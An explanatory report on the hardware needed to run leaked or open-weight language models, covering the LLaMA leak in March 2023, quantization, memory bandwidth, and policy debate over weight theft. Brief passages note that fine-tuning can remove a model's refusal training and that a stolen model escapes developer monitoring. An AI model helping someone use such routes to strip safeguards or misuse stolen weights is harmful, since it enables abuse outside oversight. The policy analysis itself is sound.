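# How quickly leaked and released large language models came to run on modest hardware

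## What it takes to run a language model once its weights are in hand

A large language model is a program that continues text. Almost everything it can do comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights are ordinary files, and anyone with a copy can load them into free software and run the model. Some developers publish their weights for download, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep their weights private, though copies sometimes leak. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with researchers, leaked onto the internet, and hobbyists were soon running the model on laptops. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a far larger model, and within days or weeks people were running it on second-hand servers and linked Macs. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model, or how hard to guard one, needs to know how much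 of an obstacle hardware still is for someone who has the weights.

### Why running a model takes less than training it

Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, or weights, so a 7B model has 7 billion weights. The model processes text as tokens, which *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip-research institute imec, describes as chunks made of words, parts of words, spaces or punctuation. On average, a token is somewhat shorter than an English word. To generate text, the model computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

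Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six per parameter for each token of training text, because the computer must also calculate how to correct each weight. Training text contains trillions of tokens. Training a 7B model on one trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.2 × 10²² operations, while generating a 1,000-token answer with the finished model takes about 1.4 × 10¹³, three billion times fewer.

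Training also takes more memory. Alongside each weight, the computer stores the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. With the most common method, this brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7B model. Someone who only runs the model doesn't need the corrections or averages, since the weights stay fixed. Ha, Rhee and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *HyPAIC*, a design study from the memory maker SK hynix. They propose keeping the weights in a fast kind of flash memory, which wears out under repeated writing but suits data that a computer only reads.

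### How much memory the model fills

The size of the weights follows from one rule:

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a 7B model takes 7 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 14 billion bytes, or 14 GB. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of precision. At 4 bits, the same model takes 3.5 GB.

Real files are a little larger, because model names round the parameter count and 4-bit formats store scaling factors alongside the weights. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, lists the 16-bit weights of Qwen-2.5-7B at 15.2 GB. Ha and colleagues put Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model with one trillion parameters, at 562.5 GB in a 4-bit format, or 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate, a 7B model "at 4 bits" is a file of about 4 GB.

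The computer needs working memory too, and most of it goes to the key-value cache. For every token in the text so far, each layer of the model produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the calculation for every later token uses again. Keeping them in memory saves computing them afresh each time. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size:

cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

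A key-value head is one of several sets of keys and values that a layer keeps in parallel. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers with 8 of these heads in each. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers apiece, which at 2 bytes per number comes to 327,680 bytes across the model. A text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long book, adds 42 GB to the memory needed, and a million tokens would add 328 GB.

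Newer designs shrink the cache, but it still grows in proportion to the text's length. In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers keep a cache of this kind, and *Minima-KV* (2026) puts the cache at 65,536 bytes per token, a fifth of the Llama figure. With older small models, the cache can take up more memory than the weights. Mistral-7B needs 128 KB per token by Chen's count, so a text of 32,768 tokens takes 4.3 GB, slightly more than the model's weights at 4 bits.

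For very large models, the cache can determine whether the model fits in memory at all. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and occupies about 493 GB in a 4-bit format. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* reports that the model does not fit on a 512 GB Mac Studio once working memory is included.

### Prompt processing and generation

A language model runs in two stages. During prompt processing, which engineers often call "prefill", the model processes the whole input and fills the key-value cache. During generation, often called "decode", it produces the answer one token at a time. The stages put very different demands on a machine because they differ in how often the processor can reuse a weight after fetching it from memory.

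During prompt processing, all the input tokens are available at the start. The processor fetches each weight once and applies it to all of them, so it spends most of its time calculating and is limited by arithmetic speed. During generation, each token depends on the one before it, so the processor has to fetch the weights again for every token and uses each weight only once per fetch. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the work at this stage at one to two operations per byte fetched.

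Modern chips can do far more than that. The programmer Willison reports in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that Nvidia's DGX Spark performs 100 trillion operations a second and reads 273 GB a second from memory. That is about 366 operations per byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle during generation. An M3 Ultra Mac Studio performs 26 trillion operations a second but reads 819 GB a second.

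Reading an 8,192-token prompt into an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, which requires at least 1.3 seconds on the Spark and 5 seconds on the Mac. The Mac, however, can generate text three times as fast as the Spark. The company EXO Labs connected the two machines, using the Spark to read the prompt and the Mac to generate the response, and reported a 2.8-fold speed-up.

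The stages tend to differ in this way, but how much depends on the model and the load. *FengHuang* (2025) finds that Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in generation as in prompt processing. According to *SPAD* (2025), memory bandwidth matters more for very long prompts and for very short ones (such as 64 tokens), which offer little chance to reuse a weight.

When generating text for many people at once, a data centre can fetch a weight once and apply it to the next token of a hundred conversations. This spreads the time taken by each fetch across all of them and uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Someone running a single conversation at home can't share fetches in this way.

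### The speed ceiling

For one user, the fetching sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A machine running a 4 GB model must read all 4 GB from memory to generate each token. If it reads 100 GB a second, it can generate at most 100 ÷ 4 = 25 tokens a second. A smaller file or faster memory would raise that limit, but a processor with twice the arithmetic speed would not.

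The cache counts towards the bytes read, as Alderson notes in an online calculator for such estimates, and it can be large for long texts. Llama-3-70B at 4 bits has roughly 35 GB of weights. A 128,000-token text adds a 42 GB cache, which reduces the maximum generation speed by more than half.

Some cards come much closer to their ceiling than others. The RTX 3090, an older gaming card, has a bandwidth of 936 GB a second, which gives a ceiling of 67 tokens a second with 14 GB of weights. The engineer Thor reports 60 to 65 in practice. In Chen's measurements of a wider range of cards, Nvidia's modest L4 reached about 81% of its ceiling when running Qwen-2.5-7B at 16 bits with a short text. The H100, a data-centre card with eleven times the L4's bandwidth, reached 27% of its ceiling and generated text only about four times as fast as the L4.

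Part of the shortfall is a fixed delay. The computer's main processor has to issue each small step of work to the graphics card, which takes up a larger share of the time on a faster card. When Chen recorded the sequence of commands and replayed it in one go, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%. The rule is therefore more accurate for cheap hardware, which has slower memory.

Quantization raises the maximum speed at which a model can generate text, but the actual gain depends on the software. Chen timed three programs running the same model at 4 bits on the L4. One took 59 milliseconds per token, barely faster than the 16-bit version's 62. Another took 45 milliseconds. The third took 17, which is 3.6 times as fast as the 16-bit version and close to what the smaller file should allow.

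### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters to produce each token, but most of the largest models are now mixture-of-experts models. These divide much of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Kimi K2.5 has one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active.

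The total number of parameters still determines how much memory a mixture-of-experts model needs, because the router chooses experts anew for each token at each layer, and any of them may be needed next. Speed depends on the number of active parameters, because the processor fetches only the experts that the router picked.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model, would take about 228 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, while Kimi K2.5 takes 562.5 GB. For each token, however, the processor reads all 228 GB of Llama and only about 18 GB of Kimi. On a machine with enough memory for either and a bandwidth of 1,200 GB a second, the ceiling is therefore about 5 tokens a second for Llama and 67 for Kimi. Kimi's design needs more memory, but the memory doesn't have to be as fast. This is usually a good trade for a home user, because memory capacity is much cheaper to buy than memory speed.

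The advantage shrinks when several people share the machine. Different users' tokens activate different experts, as Ha and colleagues point out, so the processor reads more of the model at each step.

### Where the weights can sit

A home user can keep the weights in four main places: the memory on a graphics card, the unified memory that the processor and graphics processor share in some computers, the ordinary memory of a desktop or server, and a solid-state drive. The table gives one or two examples of each, with prices from the second half of 2026. Its last column shows the speed ceiling for a 4 GB dense model.

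| Place | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Price | Price per GB | Ceiling, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $6,599 (card) | $206 | 448 |
| Unified memory | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $22,299 (computer) | $44 | 300 |
| Unified memory | Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $4,699 (computer) | $37 | 68 |
| Server memory | DDR5, eight channels | 512 GB | about 410 GB/s | $23,811 (memory only) | $47 | about 100 |
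| Desktop memory | DDR5, two channels | 128 GB | about 80 GB/s | $3,399 (memory only) | $27 | 20 |
| Solid-state disk | 4 TB drive | 4,000 GB | about 7 GB/s | $1,100 (drive only) | $0.28 | under 2 |

The graphics card's price comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*, and its bandwidth from Local AI's glossary entry *Memory Bandwidth*. The Mac's price comes from TechRadar, and its bandwidth from Apple's *Mac Studio* page. Ha and colleagues give the Spark's figures. The server memory and disk prices come from Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, and the desktop memory price from Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months*. The server bandwidth is calculated for eight channels of DDR5-6400 memory read together, each carrying about 51 GB a second. The desktop bandwidth, roughly 80 GB a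 second, comes from canirunthis' *Bandwidth, not FLOPS*.

These prices are not strictly comparable, because the first three include a processor and the others still need a computer around them. They also date from a severe memory shortage. Even so, the differences are large enough to remain after adjusting for these factors. Graphics memory is the fastest and costs several times as much per gigabyte as the rest. Disk space costs almost nothing by comparison but is more than a hundred times slower than the memory of a large Mac. A card with more memory is not necessarily faster. Hardware Corner's *How Memory Chips Determine GPU Memory Bandwidth for Local LLM Inference* describes a 96 GB card design in which pairs of chips share one channel, which doubles the capacity without increasing the bandwidth.

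Software can also split a model across several of these places, but the slowest one then largely determines the speed. Suppose a 40 GB dense model has 32 GB of its weights on an RTX 5090 and the remaining 8 GB in desktop memory. For each token, reading the weights on the card takes 18 milliseconds, and reading those in desktop memory takes 100. The model can therefore generate at most 8.5 tokens a second, compared with 45 if the card could hold all the weights. It would be much slower still if the remaining 8 GB were on a disk.

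### The hardware floor

A model's hardware floor is the cheapest hardware that can run it at a stated quality, speed and input length for a stated number of users. The term is meaningless without these conditions, because a user willing to wait long enough could run almost any model from a disk.

The minimum price of hardware that can run a model depends on the speed required. Ha and colleagues simulated Kimi K2.5 at 4 bits on different numbers of linked DGX Sparks. If speed is unimportant, one Spark at $4,699 is enough, provided its disk can hold the weights. Two Sparks stay below 10 tokens a second over a whole task. Four, at about $18,800, exceed 10, but only when the input is short (2,000 tokens) and the output long. Their combined memory is 512 GB, so some of the 562.5 GB of weights stays on disk. Eight Sparks hold all the weights in memory and exceed 50 tokens a second in every case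 tried, but they cost about $37,600, eight times the price of one.

Ha and colleagues call speeds below 10 tokens a second impractical and treat 50 as the standard for smooth interactive use. That is reasonable for a product, but someone who leaves a machine working overnight might accept much slower speeds.

The minimum hardware also depends on the number of users. Eight Sparks can run only one Kimi K2.5 task at 50 tokens a second, so serving another user at the same speed takes more hardware. With Qwen3.5-35B, a much smaller model, one Spark can run four tasks at once at that speed with inputs of 2,000 tokens, or three with inputs of 32,000.

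The hardest condition to state is how good the model's answers must be. A 7B model needs at least 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, but at 4 bits it fits on a laptop with 8 GB. That laptop counts as the minimum hardware for the original model only if the 4-bit version answers about as well.

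## Three views of how much the hardware matters

Few writers on this subject dispute the arithmetic in the previous section, but they draw different conclusions from it. Security researchers who worry about theft treat hardware as a minor expense for anyone who already has the weights. Researchers who study the supply of AI chips think the weights are worth little without enough chips to run them at scale. People who build home systems doubt that any fixed hardware requirement exists, since a user can nearly always buy a cheaper machine and accept less speed or lower quality. Some of the people below have argued for more than one of these positions.

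### Hardware is a small obstacle

Sella Nevo directs the Meselson Center at RAND, an American research organisation, and led its work on protecting model weights. In a 2024 interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he began with the cost of producing the weights. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, excluding staff and infrastructure. Someone who copies the weights avoids these costs. Running the model then usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, which Nevo called "negligible". A thief would also need some skill in machine learning and knowledge of the model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged and what each one calculates. The weights don't always reveal the architecture, but Nevo considered both requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

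At half a cent per 1,000 tokens, $78 million would buy about 16 trillion tokens. A person who used a million tokens a day would pay $5 a day and take more than 40,000 years to use them all. A price per token spreads the cost of the hardware over all the tokens it produces, which suits someone who rents a share of a busy machine, but a buyer pays for the whole machine in advance, however little it runs.

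*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the report by Nevo and five colleagues that prompted the interview, makes the same case. It lists only two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model: the computing power to run it and the architecture. Nevo and colleagues consider the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A thief who could take the weights would therefore probably get the architecture too. The argument doesn't depend on models being small, because the report assumes that the best models take up terabytes and will keep growing, and still treats the cost of running one as minor.

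Nevo worries most about misuse. A developer can monitor people who use a model through its website, but not people who run their own copy. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether a stolen model would soon be out of date. Nevo agreed that this matters in competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. Being out of date matters much less if someone uses the model "to do something terrible", because a better model elsewhere doesn't undo the harm.

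Willison (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, having run the 13B version of LLaMA on a laptop within a week of the leak. Models comparable to GPT-3 usually needed several data-centre cards at $8,000 or more each, and Willison had expected "a few more years" to pass before one would run on a personal machine. After the laptop test, Willison wrote that "the genie is out of the bottle". Companies such as OpenAI had been able to limit how people used their models, which gave the public what Willison called "a thin layer of defence" against spam, romance scams and disinformation, but those limits don't apply to a model on someone's own computer.

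RAND's researchers have kept to their position since. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that Nevo co-wrote, compares stolen weights with stolen know-how, such as a better training method. Know-how helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to train a model with it. A weights file, they write, gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability", and they attach no condition about the chips needed to run it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposed special buildings for running models, designed to keep the weights from the most capable states even if that meant limited connections and fixed software. Those states have their own data centres, so the proposal is little evidence of what a hobbyist could do with the same file.

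*China's AI Heist*, an article from May 2026, comes closer to the hobbyist's case. It describes capable models moving rapidly from giant data centres to laptops and phones, thanks to better chips and smaller, smarter models. This is partly a different claim from Nevo's. A small new model that matches a large old one offers the same abilities on less powerful hardware, but it doesn't make the largest new models any easier to run.

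### Hardware decides what the weights are worth

Lennart Heim, who also worked at RAND, studies the chips that AI depends on. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, he discussed reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If an answer takes ten seconds instead of one, the same chips can serve only a tenth as many people. A company short of chips might reach one million users instead of ten million. It would then collect less data and earn less, leaving it less money to buy chips for its next model. Heim also thinks of AI agents as a workforce, so a company with ten times the chips can put ten times as many of them to work.

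Later in the same interview, though, Heim called stealing weights "a shortcut". Training may take tens of thousands of graphics processors, or GPUs, but it produces a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. Heim said people who get that file "reduce or even bypass the need for GPUs entirely". This seems to contradict the point about reasoning, since a stolen model still needs a chip to reason.

Both statements can be true, because someone who has the file does not need chips to train the model but still needs chips to run it, and how many depends on the number of users. In the previous section's example, training a 7B model took as many operations as generating three billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. One person asking 30 questions a day would take about 270,000 years to use that much computing. A service with ten million such users would take ten days, or one day if the answers were ten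 times as long. Stealing the file therefore saves the lone user nearly all the computing the model would ever require of them, while it saves the service the equivalent of ten days' operation.

Heim and Huang draw this distinction in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*. It discusses the American restrictions on selling chips to China and was written in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. They argue that a shortage of chips could be a serious barrier to uses that need a model running on a large scale, such as mass surveillance, but has less effect on "single-user applications". They add that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing power to run models, and that some of this work feeds back into development, because companies train new models on text generated by existing ones. A country that can run a model only on a small scale will therefore also be slower to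 improve on it.

Toby Ord of Oxford University applies the argument to theft in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He imagines that training stops growing at about the level of GPT-5 while developers spend 100 times as much computing on each task. The same chips could then handle only 1% as many tasks at once. A thief who wanted to use the model widely would face the same running costs as the developer, and since these would make up most of the total, stealing the weights would save relatively little.

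Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few very good answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons. They can let a model work on each answer for a long time, which could bring more models up to the standard they need. Ord also became more cautious over the year. In the February version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expected heavier use of computing after release to "lower" the importance of securing weights, but by October the wording was "somewhat lower".

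A thief might also want to sell access to the model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia would have too few GPUs and too small an operation to match OpenAI's prices. Larger operations have an advantage because a busy data centre shares each fetch of the weights among many customers. A stolen model that was not yet on the market might sell at first, but Banerjee expects that the company it came from would release its own best model and undercut the thief. Selling the file to another government might bring in $100 million or more, though Banerjee doubts the file would be worth much if free open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

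Banerjee also lists motives that don't depend on finding customers. Thieves could strip out the safeguards and misuse the model, or use an unreleased model for their own AI research. Misuse might take very little hardware, but speeding up a whole country's research would take a great deal, by Heim's reasoning about agents as a workforce. Banerjee describes the piece as a quick list written in little more than an hour, and it contains no estimate of what a thief's service would cost to run.

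The same reasoning applies to models that developers publish. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people access to it. A developer releases a model by making its weights available, but whether people can use it depends on what the paper calls resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, tools and interfaces) and utility (whether the model does what they need, for instance in their language). By this standard, a closed model with a free chat page can be more accessible than an open-weight model that few people can afford to run.

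Solaiman and colleagues calculate the hardware cost of running DeepSeek V3, the 671B model from which DeepSeek developed R1. They list the recommended hardware as eight Nvidia H200 cards at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before the cost of a server. DeepSeek then charged $1.10 per million tokens of output on its own service, so the same money would have bought about 230 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits needed twelve H100 cards, costing about $300,000, to handle texts of the maximum length. High costs shut out poorer researchers, but Solaiman and colleagues point out that they can also deter people with harmful aims. They acknowledge that quantization reduces the computing power a model needs, so a user willing to compress V3 could pay less than $256,000.

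Some Chinese developers have their own weights but too few chips to serve everyone who might use them. The analyst Chan told Scientific American in 2026 that this shortage makes publishing weights more attractive, though it is not the only reason. Once the weights are public, hosting companies elsewhere can offer the model on hardware they have already paid for, which Chan likened to "an amplifying effect."

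### There is no fixed minimum

EXO Labs, whose linked Spark and Mac appeared in the previous section, also ran DeepSeek V3 on eight Mac Minis with 512 GB of memory between them. EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* explains the result by the mismatch between calculating and fetching, which it expresses as the number of parameters a processor can calculate with each second (C) and the number it can fetch (M):

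C = operations per second ÷ operations per parameter

M = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes per parameter

EXO Labs lists Apple's M4 Max chip at 34 trillion operations a second, with a memory bandwidth of 546 GB a second. At two operations and two bytes per parameter, the chip can process 17 trillion parameters a second (C) and fetch 273 billion (M), a ratio of 62. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs about 330 trillion operations a second and has a bandwidth of 1,008 GB a second, which gives a ratio of 327. For a single user, the Mac therefore leaves a smaller share of its arithmetic capacity unused.

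The ratio also roughly indicates how many conversations a machine can handle at once before arithmetic becomes the limit, ignoring the memory each conversation uses. By this estimate, the M4 Max can handle about 60 and the RTX 4090 more than 300. A machine that suits one person may therefore be a poor choice for a company with many customers.

A model's size also doesn't determine how fast it runs. On the Mac Minis, DeepSeek V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, generated text faster than Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model about a tenth of its total size that uses all its parameters for each token. Software can also increase speed by using some of the processor's idle arithmetic capacity. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory for several tokens at once.

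EXO Labs still assumed that all the parameters had to fit in memory. By March 2026 hobbyists had dropped that requirement. Willison (2026) describes how they kept most of a mixture-of-experts model on a solid-state drive and loaded the experts for each token as needed. One hobbyist reported running the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 GB of memory, about a sixth the size of the model's 4-bit weights. These runs were slow, at one or two tokens a second or less, but Willison thought the technique "has legs" and noted that the hobbyists were using automated experiments to look for further gains.

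On this view, an owner chooses what to give up. Compressing the weights further may make the answers worse, while moving them to a disk slows the model without changing its answers. Someone with eight linked DGX Sparks and someone with a single laptop can run the same Kimi file. But the evidence for laptops is limited, because Willison passed on individual hobbyists' reports, which gave at most a speed and included no test of answer quality.

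### Five questions on which the views part

1. How long does software delay use? Nobody can use a weights file without a program that runs it. Willison remarked in 2023 that LLaMA was not much good on its own to people who found it too hard to run on a laptop, and credited Georgi Gerganov's free program llama.cpp with solving the problem. If programmers can produce such software within days of getting a new model, Nevo is right to treat know-how as a small matter. If it takes them months, or they need the developer's help, there is a period in which having the file is worth much less.

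2. Does compression spoil the model? Most of the cheap machines in these accounts run quantized weights. Meta reported that LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 on most tests, but that result was for the uncompressed model, which takes 26 GB. Willison's laptop ran a version of just under 8 GB. If compression does serious damage, home users have been running something worse than the model whose test results they quote, and the true minimum is closer to the eight H200 cards that Solaiman and colleagues describe.

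3. Is slow good enough? At two tokens a second, a model takes about 83 minutes to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Someone who wants one dangerous answer can wait that long. Someone with a thousand such questions would wait 58 days, and a surveillance agency with millions of messages to read could not use the machine at all. Nevo has the first kind of user in mind and Heim mostly the last, but a great deal of ordinary work lies between them.

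4. Is the hardware floor falling? Tobias Sytsma of RAND expects the cost of reproducing an ability to fall once someone has demonstrated it. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, attributes this to better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge, and models how falling costs give more and more actors a reason to acquire the ability. Heim likewise told ChinaTalk that a task which once took 500 GPU-hours might now take 100. Meanwhile the largest open-weight models have grown from tens of billions of parameters to a trillion, and memory has become much more expensive. Last year's abilities could therefore be getting cheaper to run at home while this year's best model moves further out of reach.

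5. Do released models tell us about stolen ones? The public record of home use comes from models like R1, which DeepSeek published, and LLaMA, whose design Meta had described before the weights leaked. Hobbyists knew how these models worked and could share their software openly. A thief with the weights of a closed model might have to work out its architecture and write the software in secret, and the model might also be much larger. RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4's weights alone take up terabytes. On the other hand, a thief backed by a government would have far more money and hardware than any hobbyist.

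## LLaMA in March 2023: from leak to laptop in about a week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Anyone could read the paper and download the code for running the models, but Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later the weights were on a public message board, and eight days after that the smallest model was running on laptops.

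### The leak

According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, the user llamanon posted the weights on the message board 4chan at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March. The post linked to a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from others who already have it. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* and Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* both date the leak to Friday 3 March. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still Thursday in Europe and America when llamanon posted. The first post was probably on Thursday, and the link may not have spread widely until Friday. Someone also proposed adding the torrent to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth.

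Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher (shawwn on GitHub), told The Verge in an interview on 6 March what happened next. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so Presser looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link Meta had sent the leaker, and it still worked. At 220 MB a second, the full set of about 240 GB takes about 18 minutes to download, and Presser was experimenting with the models within half an hour. Presser then told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours.

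By then it was about two in the morning. Hosting companies usually charge for every gigabyte that visitors download, which can cost thousands of dollars for a popular model. Cloudflare, however, had a storage service without this charge. Presser copied all the files to it in 90 minutes and changed a public download script to fetch them from there. The post announcing the new copy had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview.

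Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Meta also said it would keep sharing its research openly (Fortune, 2023). It sent takedown requests for the copies, alleging copyright infringement, and Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. Takedown requests could remove copies from websites, but the torrent had no central host and stayed available. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company's safeguards appeared "to have been minimal", according to a statement from Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

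Early reactions differed on how much the leak mattered. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that policy discussions were turning towards controlling models and the computers that train them. Controls on training computers don't stop people from copying a finished model that is already circulating. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, expected hardware to be the main limit. Computing quotes her as saying that "most people don't own the hardware" to run the largest version at all.

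### The first runs on home machines

Meta had written its code for data-centre hardware. StorageReview lists the code's default requirements as one graphics card for the 7B model, two for the 13B, four for the 33B and eight for the 65B. In a post reproduced in gHacks' *Brace for impact*, a user who loaded the 7B model on 4 March reported that it took about 22 GB of graphics memory, which few gaming cards had.

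Programmers started adapting the code almost at once. On the evening of 3 March, about 28 hours after llamanon's post, tloen (2023) began *llama-int8*, a version that stored each weight in 8 bits. According to its notes, which appear in jorahn's modified *llama-int8*, the 13B model ran on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. Jorahn's version needed about 8.4 GB for the 7B model and 15.5 GB for the 13B. Four hours after tloen, markasoftware (2023) started *llama-cpu*, a version that ran on ordinary processors without a graphics card.

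Those times show when each programmer created the project, but the code may not have worked until later. Analytics India Magazine reports that over the first weekend people ran LLaMA on a single RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card. One person ran the 7B model on a desktop's Ryzen processor at several words a second. Home computers were running LLaMA about five days before llama.cpp existed.

Many people who tried the model were disappointed, which Presser attributed to the program's default settings. A setting called temperature determines how often the program picks less likely tokens, and Presser thought Meta's default of 0.8 was too high. The program also lacked a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have just appeared, so the model kept repeating itself. After changing these settings, Presser thought the output was very close to that of Davinci, the largest version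 of GPT-3. Presser had mostly asked about Star Trek, so this is weak evidence of the model's general ability, but it does suggest that a few lines of code can make a good model look bad at first.

Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp on Friday 10 March. He wrote in the notes to *llama.cpp* (2023) that he had put it together in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly". The program compressed the 7B model from 13 GB to about 4 GB and ran it on a Mac's main processor, taking 54.5 milliseconds per token, or about 18 tokens a second. It needed no other software packages, and Rickard, in *Local LLaMA on a Mac M1* (2023), put its length at a little under 1,000 lines. But it could run only the 7B model, and the text usually deteriorated after 30 to 40 tokens. Gerganov did not yet know how much of this the compression caused.

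Willison had the 7B model running on a MacBook Pro that night and the 13B model the next morning. In the output recorded in the working notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, the 7B model correctly gave Neil Armstrong's age, middle initial and landing date, and wrote a usable Python function. Asked to continue a list of punning names for a coffee shop run by beavers, the 13B model soon produced little but "Beaver Beaver Beaver". This looks like the fault Presser had found in Meta's program, and the options Willison listed for llama.cpp did not include a repetition penalty. A log from 12 March shows one, so llama.cpp had a repetition penalty within two days of its release.

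Willison recorded the next few days in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023). On 12 March the programmer cocktailpeanut released Dalai, which reduced the installation to a short command. Artem Andreenko got the 7B model running at about 10 seconds per token on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's single-board computer, with 4 GB of memory. The weights alone would have filled the Pi's memory, so it was probably moving part of them to and from its storage card. On 13 March Anish Thite ran the model on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. The next day someone reported one second per token on the older Pixel 5, so most of the delay on the Pixel 6 must have come from the software or its settings.

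### The 65B model

All of these runs used the two smallest models. Gerganov had suggested in his notes that the 65B model should run "in theory" on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory, and someone published figures about two days later. *llama.cpp 65B run* (zitterbewegung, 2023) records a run on the afternoon of 12 March at 548 milliseconds per token, or about 1.8 tokens a second. The model used 41 GB of memory on a machine with about 64 GB, apparently a MacBook Pro. A commenter was grateful for the numbers because many people had said the 65B model worked but had given no figures. Others had therefore probably run it slightly earlier, but not with llama.cpp before the night of 10 March, when the program still supported only the 7B model.

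The 65B file was nearly ten times as large as the 7B file, and each token took ten times as long as in Gerganov's own test. The two runs may have used different Macs, but a dense model's time per token should grow roughly in proportion to its size. Before llama.cpp, running the 65B model usually meant finding a server with eight A100 data-centre cards, although Presser said on 6 March that one A100, rented for about $2 an hour, was enough.

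The table gives the speeds people reported in those five days. The last column shows how long each machine would take to write 400 tokens, about 300 words.

| Date | Machine | Model | Tokens per second | Time for 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Mac (Gerganov's test) | 7B | 18 | 22 seconds |
| 12 March | Raspberry Pi 4, 4 GB | 7B | 0.1 | 67 minutes |
| 12 March | 64 GB computer, apparently a MacBook Pro | 65B | 1.8 | 3.7 minutes |
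| 13 March | Pixel 6 phone | 7B | 0.04 | 2.9 hours |
| 14 March | Pixel 5 phone | 7B | 1 | 6.7 minutes |

The Raspberry Pi and the Pixel 6 attracted attention because they were so small, but they ran models too slowly for conversation. The laptops were fast enough to use. Biderman's remark still holds after the 65B run, since few people owned a laptop with 64 GB of memory, although such laptops were sold in shops.

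### Why it took so little time

Gerganov could look up how LLaMA was built. Meta's paper introducing the models, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), gives the number of layers, the size of each layer and the three main changes to the standard design. Meta's code showed exactly how the parts fitted together, and both tloen and markasoftware started from a copy of it.

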